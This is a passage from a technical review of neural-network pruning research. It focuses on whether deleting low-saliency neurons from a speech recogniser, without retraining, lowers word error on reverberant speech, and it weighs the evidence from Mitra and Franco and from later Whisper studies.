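Le Cun and colleagues tested Optimal Brain Damage on a digit-reading network, using about 9,300 training and 3,350 test examples from one database of handwritten postcode digits and printed digits. After they deleted 1,500 of the network's 2,578 parameters and retrained the rest, the test error barely changed. This is a good result for compression, but it doesn't show that deletion reduces errors. They also found that training error rose more slowly when they chose which parameters to delete using Optimal Brain Damage rather than magnitude, but this doesn't show which score is better for new data.

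The improvement Le Cun and colleagues reported came partly from a redesign by hand. When they plotted the saliencies of an earlier network with 10,000 parameters, they saw that they could remove its second-to-last layer, which halved the number of parameters. The mean squared error rose tenfold on the training digits and by 50% on the test digits, yet the network misclassified fewer test digits. Whether generalisation improved therefore depends on which error is measured. They don't say how many fewer digits were misclassified, and they describe the overall gain in accuracy as slight.

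Hassibi and Stork went further, arguing that Optimal Brain Surgeon generalises better than other pruning methods because it can remove more weights for the same training error. After testing it on the nine-weight "exclusive or" network, they applied it to the MONK's problems, three small artificial classification tasks, where it cut networks of 58, 39 and 39 weights to 14, 15 and 4 without retraining. Test accuracy stayed at 100%, 100% and 97.2%, so pruning did not improve it on any of the three tasks, though the first two networks had no test errors to remove.

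Their better evidence comes from NETtalk, a network that learns to pronounce English text. They started with 5,546 weights and a test error of 5,259, pruned to 2,438 weights, retrained, and pruned again to 1,560. Test error fell about 11%, to 4,701. Some of that improvement may have come from the retraining, since they give no figure for an unpruned network with the same extra training.

*Optimal Brain Surgeon* (OBS), a follow-up by Hassibi, Stork and colleagues, looked at retraining more closely. Its main task was to train a 64-weight network to separate two overlapping categories of random points, with 1,000 points for training and 1,000 for testing, both drawn from the same distributions. Pruning with OBS and no retraining steadily lowered the test error until 22 weights had been removed. Pruning with Optimal Brain Damage, with 60 rounds of retraining after each deletion, raised the test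 error on average. Hassibi and colleagues concluded that retraining had made the network fit the noise in the training set again.

If this is right, the usual last step of pruning can undo the benefit of the earlier ones. But the two methods differed both in how they chose weights and in what they did afterwards, so we can't tell from the experiment which difference mattered. In the practical example, a network for controlling a photocopier, Optimal Brain Surgeon (OBS) barely improved on the original network. Pruning from 65 weights to 34 changed the error from 0.0124 to 0.012 with OBS and to 0.023 with Optimal Brain Damage.

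### An early information score for whole neurons

These experiments all deleted individual weights. In *Information Measure Based Skeletonisation*, Ramachandran and Pratt removed whole hidden neurons. They treated each neuron as a switch that is on when its output exceeds 0.5, and scored it by the mutual information between the switch and the correct label. The procedure picks the neuron with the highest score and splits the training examples into those that turn it on and those that don't. It repeats this within each group, recalculating the scores each time, until all the examples in a group belong to one class. It then deletes every neuron it did not pick.

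This procedure differs from deleting the lowest-ranked neurons because it can delete a neuron that ranks above one it keeps. Suppose, as a made-up example, there are four examples of class 1 and four of class 2. Neuron A is on for all of class 1 and one stray example of class 2, so it carries 0.55 bits of information about the class. Neuron B is on only for the stray example and carries 0.14 bits. A third neuron is an exact copy of A. The procedure picks A first, then B to separate the stray example from class 1, and then stops. It deletes the copy of A even though the copy carries more information about the class than B does.

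Ramachandran and Pratt tried the method on two vowel-recognition tasks and on the diagnosis of heart disease, with ten networks for each task. The table gives the average change in the number of correct test answers immediately after deletion and after retraining. As a control for the second comparison, they gave the original networks extra training with the same number of weight updates as the pruned ones.

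| Task | Test examples | Neurons removed | Change before retraining | Change after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three vowels | 150 | 10.1 of 20 | +0.1 | −0.3 |
| Eleven vowels | 462 | 5.8 of 30 | −2.4 | +0.3 |
| Heart disease | 410 | 9.6 of 20 | −12.2 | −0.4 |

None of these changes was statistically significant at the study's unusually strict threshold of 0.001. At the common 5% threshold, the loss in performance on heart disease straight after deletion would have been significant, but retraining reversed it within 30 passes through the data. The pruned networks did not clearly do better than the originals on any task, with or without retraining.

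The eleven-vowel task comes closest to testing domain mismatch, because its test vowels came from speakers who were not in the training set. Removing a fifth of the neurons made no visible difference on this task after retraining, although the uncertainty was about eight answers either way.

Ramachandran and Pratt proposed, as future work, also removing the neurons responsible for overfitting, so they evidently did not think the neurons they had already removed were causing it. In their textbook *Neural Smithing*, Reed and Marks (1999) argued more generally that pruning methods pick parts with little effect on the output, so removing them may leave the network's behaviour, including its mistakes, much the same. They added that if the remaining weights are left unchanged, the pruned network is unlikely to respond more smoothly than the original, especially if the method removes small weights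 and keeps large ones.

### Fewer neurons and noisier inputs

All this suggests that deletion is harmless and perhaps pointless, but Kruschke (1989), in *Distributed bottlenecks for improved generalization in back-propagation networks*, gave a reason to think it could do harm. He accepted that a narrow layer sometimes improves generalisation. But he argued, without measuring it, that when the same information has to pass through fewer neurons, each has to make finer distinctions, and the network becomes more sensitive to noise and damage.

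Kruschke's remedy was to train a layer's weights towards a low rank without removing any neurons. Let $R$ be the rank of the matrix of weights into a layer of $N$ neurons from a layer of $M$, which is the number of independent input directions to which the layer responds. If $R$ is smaller than $M$, the layer does not respond to some kinds of variation in its input, which helps if those variations are irrelevant. The layer can have a low $R$ and still keep many neurons, whose responses then overlap. Deleting neurons always reduces $N$ but may not reduce $R$, so it can remove this overlap without stopping the layer from responding to irrelevant variation.

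Sietsma and Dow came closest to testing this. In 1988 they reported that one could train a network larger than necessary, then prune it to a small one that performed as well as the original or better. In *Creating artificial neural networks that generalize* (1991), they tested the bolder hypothesis that networks with few neurons in the first hidden layer generalise better than networks with many.

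They looked for redundant neurons instead of computing a saliency score. If a neuron gave the same output for every training example, they removed it and adjusted the biases of the neurons it fed. If two neurons always gave identical or opposite outputs, they merged them and combined their outgoing weights. Real neurons are seldom exactly constant or exactly alike, so a person had to inspect the network and decide which neurons to remove or merge. In a second stage, they removed neurons that differed from the others but were not strictly needed for the task. If this left the next layer with a problem that no single layer can solve, such as "exclusive or", they inserted an extra layer.

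They pruned in this way down to the smallest network that could still do the task, and tested it on training inputs corrupted by noise and on new patterns from each class. The hypothesis that smaller networks generalise better was false for networks trained with noisy inputs. The minimal networks classified the training set correctly but generalised poorly compared with larger ones.

One of Sietsma and Dow's examples helps show how that can happen. It has four training patterns and three on-off neurons, two of which are enough to tell the patterns apart. Suppose the three neurons represent the patterns as 000, 011, 101 and 110, and the next layer has to single out each pattern. With the boundaries in the best places, a disturbance to the neurons' outputs must have a size of at least 0.58 to push a pattern across one. Removing the third neuron shortens the codes to 00, 01, 10 and 11, and reduces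 that minimum to 0.35. Both versions get all four patterns right, so the loss would not show up in accuracy on the training set.

The redundancy tests have a similar limitation. Merging two neurons is safe if their incoming weights are the same, because they will then respond alike to any input. If they only agree on the training examples, they may disagree on noisy ones. Likewise, a neuron that is constant on the training set may start to vary when the input changes. Sietsma and Dow also noticed that networks trained with noise tend to have fewer removable neurons, as one would expect if the noise makes the network use neurons that would otherwise be spare.

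This is the best early evidence against the idea that removing spare neurons improves robustness, but its scope is limited. Sietsma and Dow pruned to the minimum, while Mitra and Franco removed between 2% and 12% of a layer, and a network can perform worse at the minimum yet still benefit from light pruning. Training with noise also exposed the network to inputs similar to the noisy test inputs, so that test may have been closer to in-domain than out-of-domain. Added noise is also a poor proxy for an echo, which carries a delayed copy of the speech itself, so overlapping neurons that average out noise won't necessarily help with echoes.

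Reed and Marks cite Sietsma and Dow's work for small networks that generalised well, which sounds like the opposite finding mostly because the comparison is different. Pruning had produced small networks that training from random weights could not reliably produce at the same size. A pruned network can easily be better than a small one trained from scratch and still be worse than the large one it came from. Testing whether deletion helps requires comparing the pruned network with the large one.

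### How much harm do spare neurons do?

Researchers hoped pruning would improve generalisation because they believed that spare neurons cause overfitting. *Overfitting in Neural Nets* (Caruana, Lawrence and Giles, 2000) tested that belief by training unpruned networks with hidden layers of 2 to 800 neurons. The networks were trained on seven problems, including NETtalk, a robot arm, sonar readings from a robot in a corridor and camera images for steering a car. The training sets were kept small, at 100 to 1,000 examples, so that overfitting could occur.

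With early stopping, the largest networks did worse than smaller ones on only three of the seven problems, and by so little that it took many runs to confirm the difference. A network slightly too small usually generalised worse than one far too large. Caruana and colleagues quote an earlier study of hand-printed characters, in which Martin and Pittman (1991) found only marginal and inconsistent signs that restricting a network's capacity improved generalisation.

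They also looked into why the spare neurons did so little harm. They saved the best NETtalk network of each size from 10 to 400 hidden neurons, then trained one with 800 and compared its outputs with the saved networks' after every pass through the data. The large network's outputs were closest first to those of the 10-neuron network, then the 25-neuron one, then the 50-neuron one, and so on. Stopping it at the right moment therefore gave much the same result as choosing a smaller network. This depended on the training method, since large networks trained with conjugate gradient, a faster algorithm, overfitted noticeably on a simple curve-fitting task.

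If early stopping already limits overfitting as a smaller network would, there should be little left for pruning to remove. The evidence is mixed. Hassibi and colleagues had also pruned a network stopped at its lowest test error, and OBS lowered that error further, with the best result after 17 deletions. However, they used the same test points to choose when to stop training and to judge the pruned networks, and the errors they plotted differ by only a few per cent.

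Mitra and Franco also stopped training early, so if Caruana and colleagues are right, pruning should have done little to improve their dense network in-domain. That account is less helpful out-of-domain, because if the held-out data used to decide when to stop resemble the training set, training can stop at the right time for close microphones and the network can still have learned details that hurt it in an echoing room.

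## The 2020 speech experiment: deleting low-saliency neurons

Mitra and Franco's held-out data resembled their training set. *Leveraging Deep Neural Network Activation Entropy to cope with Unseen Data* (Mitra and Franco, 2017) appears to describe the same recogniser as the 2020 paper, since the error rates on reverberant speech match to the decimal. None of the speech they used to decide when to stop training was reverberant. The 2020 experiment tests whether deleting neurons after training can lower the error on reverberant speech.

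### The recogniser and its two kinds of speech

The recogniser divides sound into frames 10 milliseconds apart and describes each by its energy in 40 frequency bands. The network takes in 17 frames at once, a little under a fifth of a second. In the 2017 version, two convolutional layers process these frames in parallel, one with 75 filters that run along time and one with 200 that run along frequency. Their combined output goes through four fully connected layers of 2,048 neurons each. The network's last layer estimates which of about 3,000 fragments of speech sounds is present, and a separate search finds the word sequence that best fits those estimates. Deleting a neuron can therefore change the estimates considerably without changing the recognised words.

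The training speech comes from Aurora-4, which has 7,180 utterances (about 15 hours) of people reading sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. Its makers added six kinds of background noise and varied the microphone. The in-domain test has 330 utterances in 14 versions, so the dense network's 9.1% is an average over very different conditions. The 2017 version of the network got 2.9% of words wrong on clean speech and 14.3% on noisy speech recorded with other microphones.

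For out-of-domain speech, Mitra and Franco used recordings from the REVERB challenge, a 2014 contest in processing reverberant speech. Most of these are simulations. The organisers measured how a room responds to sound and applied that response to clean recordings. If $s(t)$ is the clean speech, $h(k)$ the strength of the echo that arrives after a delay $k$, and $n(t)$ the background noise, the microphone receives

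$$y(t) = \sum_k h(k)\,s(t-k) + n(t)$$

The simulations cover three rooms, with the microphone 50 centimetres or 2 metres from the speaker. Sound in these rooms takes between 0.25 and 0.7 seconds to fade by 60 decibels, roughly from speech to silence. The real recordings come from a separate meeting room, where sound takes 0.7 seconds to fade by the same amount and people spoke from about 1 or 2.5 metres away.

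Background noise in the simulated rooms is 20 decibels below the speech, quieter than in the Aurora-4 test, where it is 0 to 15 decibels below, so noise isn't what makes the simulated recordings hard. They differ from Aurora-4 in both reverberation and accent. The simulations start from a British English corpus, while Aurora-4 derives from American recordings, so accents may cause some of the dense network's errors. If deleting neurons lowers the error, it could be helping with either reverberation or accent.

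### What they deleted

Mitra and Franco took the trained network, ranked the neurons of one fully connected layer by one of the three scores, and removed the lowest-ranked 2% to 12% (41 to 246 neurons). They then tested the network without further changes. They repeated this for each score and for other layers, pruning one layer at a time.

The deletion results involve no retraining, and none of the rankings uses reverberant speech, so the experiment isolates the effect of deletion under domain mismatch unusually well. In a later stage, the paper adapts selected neurons by training them on speech from the new domain.

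### Forty-one neurons

The clearest result comes from removing the 2% of neurons with the lowest saliency from the first fully connected layer, directly after the convolutional filters. The table gives word error rates, with the relative change from the dense network in brackets.

| Score used for the deletion | In-domain | Simulated rooms | Real room |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (dense network) | 9.1% | 39.3% | 42.4% |
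| Magnitude | 9.2% | 38.5% (−2.0%) | 41.0% (−3.3%) |
| OBS | 9.2% | 38.2% (−2.8%) | 40.1% (−5.4%) |
| Mutual information | 9.2% | 36.6% (−6.9%) | 38.9% (−8.3%) |

All three deletions lowered the out-of-domain error itself. Deleting neurons by the mutual-information score led to 35 fewer errors per thousand words in the real room and one more per thousand in-domain. At those rates, the pruned network makes fewer errors overall if more than about 3% of its input words are spoken in similar rooms.

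The differences between scores are more trustworthy when they are based on more speech. The dense network's error rates are the ones the 2017 paper gives for the challenge's development set. That set contains 1,484 simulated utterances but only 179 real ones, from 20 speakers in all, according to *3-D Feature and Acoustic Modeling for Far-Field Speech Recognition* (2019). If a newspaper sentence averages 17 words, the real recordings contain about 3,000 words. The 1.2-point gap between OBS and mutual information is then about 36 words, which a few hard-to-recognize speakers could produce. The simulated recordings would contain about 25,000 words, so mutual information's 1.6-point lead over OBS there is about 400 words. I would put more weight on that lead than on anything in the real-room column, and little on the 0.3-point difference between magnitude and OBS in simulated rooms.

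### How much of the problem this solves

The pruned recogniser still gets more than a third of the words wrong in either kind of room. The 2017 paper reports results for two other remedies on the same development set, which can be compared with the gain from pruning.

| Recogniser | Reverberant speech it needs | In-domain | Simulated rooms | Real room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | None | 9.1% | 39.3% | 42.4% |
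| 41 neurons deleted, mutual information | None | 9.2% | 36.6% | 38.9% |
| Dense, then adapted | Recordings without transcripts | 9.5% | 24.4% | 33.7% |
| Trained on both kinds of speech | Recordings with transcripts | 8.8% | 10.3% | 21.3% |

To adapt the network, Mitra and Franco had the recogniser transcribe reverberant recordings, treated its error-filled transcripts as correct, and trained it further on those together with the original data. The dense network's in-domain error in that paper was 9.2%, 0.1 points higher than in 2020. Even this crude method reduced error more than twice as much as deletion did in the real room, and more than five times as much in the simulated ones.

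Training on both kinds of speech from the start cut the real-room error by 21.1 points. Deleting 41 neurons cut it by 3.5 points, about a sixth as much, and in the simulated rooms deletion achieved less than a tenth of the improvement from training on both. Most of the damage from reverberation evidently has little to do with the lowest-ranked neurons. The network lacks something it could only have learned from reverberant speech, and deletion can't supply that. But deletion needs no recordings from the new setting, which matters when nobody knows in advance where people will use the recogniser.

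### Deleting more

Mitra and Franco report their largest gain, a 9.6% relative reduction in error, when they used the mutual-information score to delete 8% of the neurons. This is a drop of about 4 percentage points for either starting error. Deleting 41 neurons had already achieved most of a gain that size, so deleting four times as many added little.

In-domain error rose as more neurons were deleted. At 10% deletion it was up to 6% higher in relative terms, or about half a point above the dense network's 9.1%. An engineer who ran only in-domain tests would see only this damage and have no reason to delete any neurons.

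The 9.6% is also the best result among many combinations of score, layer and number of neurons, so it is the one most likely to be partly luck. The 2% results are less affected by this selection, because 2% was the smallest deletion tested and pruning with each of the three scores beat the dense network at that level.

### Why the mutual-information score did best

The ranking of the scores varied by layer. Mutual information gave the lowest out-of-domain error in the first and third layers, and OBS did in the second. Magnitude disturbed in-domain performance least.

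A speaker's mouth moves smoothly, so the sound at one moment is related to the sound just before and after it. Mitra and Franco argue that their score succeeds because its time window captures these relations, while the other two scores don't account for time.

The in-domain results fit this account poorly. The score uses the time structure of the training speech, which the in-domain test shares, so the score should be best at finding neurons the network can spare on that test. Yet pruning by magnitude, which does not use the data, did the least damage there. The second-layer results also fit poorly, since speech is no less correlated over time when it reaches that layer, and OBS did better there. And as printed, the formula cannot use timing to favour one neuron over another.

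Reverberation also changes the relations that the score is supposed to exploit. If a signal's values at different moments are uncorrelated, adding one echo at half strength after a delay $d$ gives $y(t) = s(t) + 0.5\,s(t-d)$. The correlation between $y(t)$ and $y(t-d)$ then rises from zero to $0.5/(1 + 0.25) = 0.4$. Real speech is more complicated, but a neuron that tracks the timing of close-microphone speech well may similarly not do so in a room that smears each sound over the next. In the larger rooms, the echoes last longer than the fifth of a second that the network takes in at a time.

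Another explanation fits these results at least as well. Removing neurons by magnitude changed in-domain performance least and, in the first layer, helped least out-of-domain, perhaps because it picked neurons that did almost nothing on either kind of speech. The other scores may have picked neurons with more influence, so removing them changed more. The 2017 paper has a related idea, that the harm arises because a distortion in a few inputs to a fully connected network reaches every neuron of the next layer and spreads from there. To check this, Mitra and Franco measured how irregular the neurons' outputs were over windows of about a second. On unfamiliar noisy speech, this irregularity correlated at about 0.4 with the word error rate.

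Perhaps neurons that are barely active on training speech become active and erratic in an echoing room. An activity-based score would then find them, and deleting them would help. This is a guess, because the 2017 measurement averages over most of a layer and doesn't isolate low-saliency neurons. Comparing the outputs of the 41 deleted neurons on Aurora-4 and REVERB speech would test it directly. Computing the score with a single-frame time window would test Mitra and Franco's own explanation.

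### Later speech research

No repeat of the three-score comparison has turned up in later speech research, though one may exist. In *Investigating salient representations and label Variance in Dimensional Speech Emotion Analysis*, Mitra, Nie and Azemi (2023) used saliency for another purpose. They scored the 1,024 outputs of a large pretrained speech network by how well each predicts the emotion in a voice, then trained small emotion models on the highest-scoring ones. Because they selected the outputs before training those models, the study doesn't test deletion from a trained network.

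The 2023 work does bear on the explanation from timing, because its score is a proper correlation computed after averaging each output over the whole utterance, which discards the timing. Mitra and colleagues also tried a version with mutual information in place of correlation. With 80% of the outputs kept, the two versions tied on one test set and differed by at most 0.01 on the other, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with human raters. Under added noise and reverberation, the smaller models were no better overall. In the worst noise, keeping only 40% of the outputs raised agreement on how positive a voice sounded from 0.57 to 0.59 but lowered agreement on its energy from 0.54 to 0.48. *Modeling speech emotion with label variance and analyzing performance across speakers* (2025) later adapted the measure to choose whole layers of a pretrained network.

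Other groups have pruned newer recognisers and tested them on unfamiliar speech, with mixed results. The test acoustically closest to the 2020 one is in *On the Impact of Quantization and Pruning of Self-Supervised Speech Models*, by Pimentel, Guimarães and colleagues (2023). They removed the smallest 10% to 30% of individual weights across the whole of wav2vec 2.0, a widely used speech network, and tested it on speech with simulated room echoes. They report no gain. In medium-sized rooms, errors rose substantially once more than 15% of the weights were gone, though they barely changed for a version of the network pretrained on more varied speech. The 2020 experiment, however, removed whole neurons, and its deletion of 41 from one layer was far smaller than even the lightest pruning here.

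Studies that retrain after pruning are harder to interpret. Peng, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Structured Pruning of Self-Supervised Pre-trained Models for Speech Recognition and Understanding*, removed neurons, filters and larger units from wav2vec 2.0 while training continued. The lightly pruned networks had lower in-domain error than the original's 5.77%, and the trend was similar on recorded talks from outside the training set. However, they were trained for up to 40 more passes through the data than the original, which may explain the gain. In *Measuring the Redundancy of Decoder Layers in SpeechLLMs* (2026), removing whole layers from language models that take speech as input occasionally lowered out-of-domain error. The paper attributes this to the retraining, which it argues forces the part that links sound to text into a less specialised form. Without retraining, errors often rose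 by more than half.

The best recent support for deletion without retraining comes from *Pruning as Regularization* (Irigoyen, Söhler and Kirkedal, 2025), which deleted the smallest weights in selected parts of Whisper-small, a model with 244 million parameters. Whisper's encoder processes the sound, and its decoder writes the text one piece at a time, using self-attention to relate each new piece to those already written. The researchers chose what to delete using LibriSpeech, a collection of read audiobooks, then tested the same deletions on Common Voice, which contains recordings of volunteers with many accents, and TED-LIUM, which contains talks in reverberant halls.

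| Weights deleted | LibriSpeech, harder part | Common Voice | TED-LIUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.64% | 20.99% | 6.43% |
| Half of the decoder's self-attention | 9.26% | 18.45% | 5.79% |
| Half of the last four encoder layers | 9.92% | 19.78% | 5.86% |
| A fifth of the output layer | 10.54% | 20.11% | 6.48% |

Deleting half the self-attention weights lowered the error by 12% relative on Common Voice and 10% on TED-LIUM, slightly more than Mitra and Franco's best result. The LibriSpeech result overstates the benefit because these deletions were selected because they had done well there, but the Common Voice and TED-LIUM results don't have this bias. Whisper's training data came from all over the web, so it is less clear what counts as in-domain, and the gains may reflect a general improvement more than a special benefit under mismatch.

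The benefit also depended heavily on which part of the network the weights were deleted from. Deleting 40% of the weights in the decoder's feed-forward layers, the nearest thing in Whisper to Mitra and Franco's fully connected layers, raised the LibriSpeech error from 11.64% to 52.63%. Irigoyen and colleagues chose which weights to delete by magnitude alone, and used slope and curvature measures, which are related to the Optimal Brain scores, only to compare parts of the network. Their experiment therefore supports the finding that deletion without retraining can lower error on unfamiliar speech, but it doesn't show whether the mutual-information score would beat the others on a modern recogniser.

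## Where the gain disappears in the speech experiment

In the 2020 experiment, too, the gain depended on which part of the network was pruned. Deletion helped most when Mitra and Franco removed the lowest-saliency neurons from the first fully connected layer. They also pruned later layers, deleted neurons from the top and middle of the ranking, and combined several deletions. In many of those results the gain was smaller, and in some, deletion made performance worse.

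### The layer next to the output

The second layer behaved much like the first, and deleting up to 12% of its low-saliency neurons only slightly worsened in-domain performance. The third layer was more fragile, and deleting more than 6% of it raised the in-domain WER by over 10% relative, from 9.1% to above 10%. Mitra and Franco call this the last layer before the output, although they describe four hidden layers, so they may be counting the convolutional stage as one of the four.

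They report that pruning either of the first two layers significantly reduced out-of-domain error, but pruning the third did not. Deleting 6% of neurons by the mutual-information score reduced error by an average of 4.5% relative across the three layers. In the real room, that would be about 1.9 percentage points, less than half the best single result.

Mitra and Franco conclude that the last hidden layer has less redundancy. Its position could also explain why removing neurons there does damage. A change in the first layer passes through other layers that may dampen it, while a change in the last hidden layer goes straight into the estimates of which speech sound is present.

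Neither account gives a rule for other recognisers. When Irigoyen and colleagues deleted the smaller half of the weights in successive blocks of four Whisper-small layers, errors on the harder LibriSpeech test changed as follows:

| Block pruned | Encoder | Decoder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.64% | 11.64% |
| First four layers | 12.89% | 79.14% |
| Middle four layers | 11.84% | 12.63% |
| Last four layers | 9.92% | 20.54% |

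The decoder's last layers were fragile, but its first layers were far more so. Deletion improved the encoder only in its last layers. Peng and colleagues, whose method learned what to remove during training, also found that the upper layers of their speech network were the most redundant. An engineer who followed the 2020 experiment by pruning early layers and sparing the last ones would therefore prune the wrong part of Whisper.

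Mitra and Franco also looked briefly at pruning the convolutional layers and found it less promising, but they give no figures. One layer has 75 filters and the other has 200, so deleting 2% would remove only one or two filters from the first and four from the second.

### The top of the ranking

Mitra and Franco could delete up to 10% of the first layer's neurons (about 205) from the top of the magnitude or OBS ranking and still lower the out-of-domain error. The largest reduction was 6.8% relative, or 2.9 points in the real room. Deleting these high-saliency neurons should have been harmful if low saliency is what makes a neuron safe to delete.

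The best result from the bottom of the ranking was 9.6%, or 4.1 points. The 1.2-point difference amounts to only about 36 words, and both figures are the best of many combinations, so the comparison is too weak to show that deleting low-saliency neurons helps more.

The mutual-information score supports the original idea better. Deleting more than 4% from the top of its ranking made the first-layer results worse, while deleting 8% from the bottom gave the largest gain. In the second layer, though, deleting from the top of any of the three rankings reduced out-of-domain error. In the third, deleting more than 4% by any of the scores worsened both in-domain and out-of-domain results.

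Mitra and Franco suggest that high-saliency neurons fire on most inputs and so do little to distinguish one sound from another. This explanation fits a score that measures activity, as theirs appears to, because a neuron that is always on carries no information about what someone said. It fits OBS less well, because OBS should rank a neuron at the top only if deleting it would raise the training error substantially. If the network kept its in-domain accuracy without its highest-ranked neurons, as Mitra and Franco report for up to 4% of them, the OBS ranking was a poor measure of which neurons that accuracy depended on.

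Some of the harm from deleting the most active neurons may come from shifting the input to the neurons they feed, which would be easy to correct. If a neuron's output is always 0.9 and its outgoing weight is 0.5, adding 0.45 to the receiving neuron's bias corrects the shift exactly. Sietsma and Dow made this adjustment in 1991, but Mitra and Franco don't mention it.

### The ruinous middle

Deleting 5% of the middle-ranked neurons, those in neither the top 12% nor the bottom 12% of a layer, raised the WER from 9.1% to 16.5%, and deleting more raised it to as much as 100%. Mitra and Franco concluded that a layer has three groups of neurons, with the informative ones in the middle.

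This could happen with an activity score because it would rank rarely active and almost always active neurons at opposite ends, even though both can carry less information than neurons active half the time. If we treat each neuron as an on/off switch, one that is on 5% or 95% of the time has an uncertainty of 0.29 bits, compared with 1 bit for one that is on half the time.

The same reasoning doesn't apply to magnitude or OBS, for which damage should generally increase with rank, though not evenly. Image networks also give little support to the three-group pattern. When Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) deleted single weights and retrained in *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, the lasting damage was concentrated in a narrow band near the top.

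It is also hard to see why the damage should begin so abruptly at the 12% boundary, which was only the largest deletion Mitra and Franco tried at either end. Removing everything below that boundary in the first two layers did little harm in-domain, yet removing 5% of neurons from the middle nearly doubled the error. Those neurons may have come from just inside the boundary or from elsewhere in the middle, because Mitra and Franco don't say how they picked them. They also don't say which layer and score the 16.5% comes from.

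If the result is right, deleting about 135 neurons at random from a layer should ruin the recogniser's performance. The middle group contains 76% of the layer, so the deletion would remove roughly 102 middle-ranked neurons, or 5% of the layer. Anyone with the recogniser could test this, and a harmless deletion would be evidence against the three-group account.

Low saliency therefore can't fully explain the gain. With the mutual-information score, the lowest-scoring neurons were safer to delete than the highest-scoring ones, at least in the first layer. With the other two scores, the experiment gives more reason to avoid deleting mid-scoring neurons than to prefer deleting the lowest-scoring ones.

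### Deleting from both ends

Mitra and Franco next deleted low-saliency and high-saliency neurons together. In the first layer, they removed the 8% with the lowest saliency and the 4% with the highest, a total of 12%, or about 246 neurons. For the multi-layer tests, they removed the same percentages from the second layer, and the lowest 2% and highest 2% from the third.

The paper's tables for combined deletion give percentages of the neurons in all three layers, so a deletion listed as "8%" and confined to the first layer removes about 24% of that layer. The table here gives the share of each layer instead. All results are WERs, and dashes mark those the paper doesn't give.

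| Share of each layer deleted | Score | In-domain | Simulated, development | Real, development | Simulated, test | Real, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 9.1 | 39.3 | 42.4 | 37.8 | 46.9 |
| Layer 1: 12% | Magnitude | 9.2 | 38.1 | 41.4 | – | – |
| Layer 1: 12% | OBS | 9.6 | 37.5 | 40.4 | – | – |
| Layer 1: 12% | Mutual information | 9.3 | 35.9 | 39.2 | – | – |
| Layer 1: about 24% | Magnitude | 9.1 | 39.1 | 43.1 | 37.2 | 47.5 |
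| Layer 1: about 24% | OBS | 9.7 | 39.3 | 42.1 | 36.6 | 46.8 |
| Layer 1: about 24% | Mutual information | 9.4 | 36.9 | 41.2 | 35.5 | 46.7 |
| Layers 1 and 2: 12% each | Magnitude | 9.7 | 39.6 | 43.7 | 36.0 | 44.9 |
| Layers 1 and 2: 12% each | OBS | 9.9 | 37.0 | 41.7 | 35.1 | 43.8 |
| Layers 1 and 2: 12% each | Mutual information | 9.7 | 36.7 | 41.0 | 34.0 | 43.4 |
| Layers 1 to 3: 12%, 12%, 4% | Magnitude | 10.4 | 41.2 | 44.2 | 37.3 | 46.9 |
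| Layers 1 to 3: 12%, 12%, 4% | OBS | 10.5 | 39.0 | 44.3 | 35.1 | 44.6 |
| Layers 1 to 3: 12%, 12%, 4% | Mutual information | 9.9 | 37.8 | 42.6 | 34.4 | 44.2 |

None of these rows isolates the effect of removing either group. If the error falls, removing the low-saliency neurons may account for all of the gain while removing the high-saliency ones raises the error, or the reverse. The only hint comes from comparing separate experiments. Deleting the bottom 8% of the first layer by mutual information brought the real-room error down to about 38.3%. Deleting another 4% from the top left it at 39.2%, so the extra deletions seem to have raised the error by 0.9 points. This evidence is weak because the difference is about 27 words and the 38.3% was the best result of a search.

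Deleting more neurons more clearly reduces the gain. With the mutual-information score, removing 41 neurons from the first layer cut the real-room error by 3.5 points, removing 246 cut it by 3.2, and removing about 490 cut it by only 1.2. The other two scores show the same pattern, and with magnitude the largest deletion leaves the network worse than the dense one. The smallest deletion took neurons only from the bottom, so the deletions differ in more than size, but nothing here suggests that a heavily pruned first layer would do better.

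### Results on the test set

Mitra and Franco used the development set to decide how much to delete, so it is a poor test of these deletions. The REVERB test set is a better one. Its speakers and sentences don't overlap with those of the development set, according to *SkipConvGAN* (2022), and it has 372 real utterances, compared with 179 in the development set.

On the real recordings in that set, deleting neurons only from the first layer had almost no effect. The dense network got 46.9% of words wrong, and the pruned networks got 47.5%, 46.8% and 46.7% wrong. The pruned networks had lost about a quarter of that layer, so this result doesn't refute the gain from removing 41 neurons. But Mitra and Franco give no test-set result for the 41-neuron deletion, or for any deletion of low-saliency neurons alone, so their most striking figures haven't been checked on speech that wasn't used to choose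 the settings.

Deleting neurons from the first two layers worked much better on the real test recordings, reducing the error to 44.9%, 43.8% and 43.4%. The last figure is a gain of 3.5 points, or roughly 220 fewer word errors if the 372 utterances contain about 6,300 words. This is the paper's best evidence that deletion can help in a real room.

On the development set, pruning two layers by magnitude raised the real-room error from 42.4% to 43.7%, although the same networks' error fell by 2 points on the test set. Pruning by mutual information lowered the error by 1.4 points on one set and 3.5 on the other. On the real development recordings, the advantage of pruning two layers over pruning the first alone was 0.2 points for mutual information and 0.4 for OBS, and magnitude did worse, although Mitra and Franco say that pruning two layers was much better. Both sets have so few real recordings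 that a handful of speakers could produce differences like these. Mitra and Franco report no measure of spread for the test figures.

The results on the simulated recordings are more consistent. Every combined deletion by mutual information lowered the error on them, by 1.5 to 3.8 points across the two sets. On the simulated test speech, all nine pruned networks beat the dense one. So some gain survives, and pruning by mutual information produces it most reliably.

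Two-layer deletion raised in-domain error from 9.1% to between 9.7% and 9.9%. With mutual information, the deletion would reduce a user's total errors only if more than about 15% of all their speech came from reverberant rooms, based on the real test recordings, or 30% based on the development recordings. For the 41-neuron deletion, the threshold was about 3%.

### The missing comparisons

Mitra and Franco did not compare their three scores with random deletion, so they can't show that any of the scores was responsible for the gain. Removing 41 random neurons might have helped as much, perhaps because a small disturbance makes an overconfident network less confident. The differences between the scores suggest that the choice of neurons matters, but they don't show whether the scores would do better or worse than the best random selection.

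In *Six Layers Less*, Aagaard and Detlefsen (2026) removed each of the 32 encoder layers of a large Whisper model, one at a time, and measured the change in WER, averaged over Danish, English, German and French. Removing the six least damaging layers together, without retraining, raised the average WER from 18.2% to 21.9%. For comparison, they drew 50 random sets of six layers from the first half of the encoder. Removing one of these sets raised the average by 5 to 471 percentage points, depending on the set.

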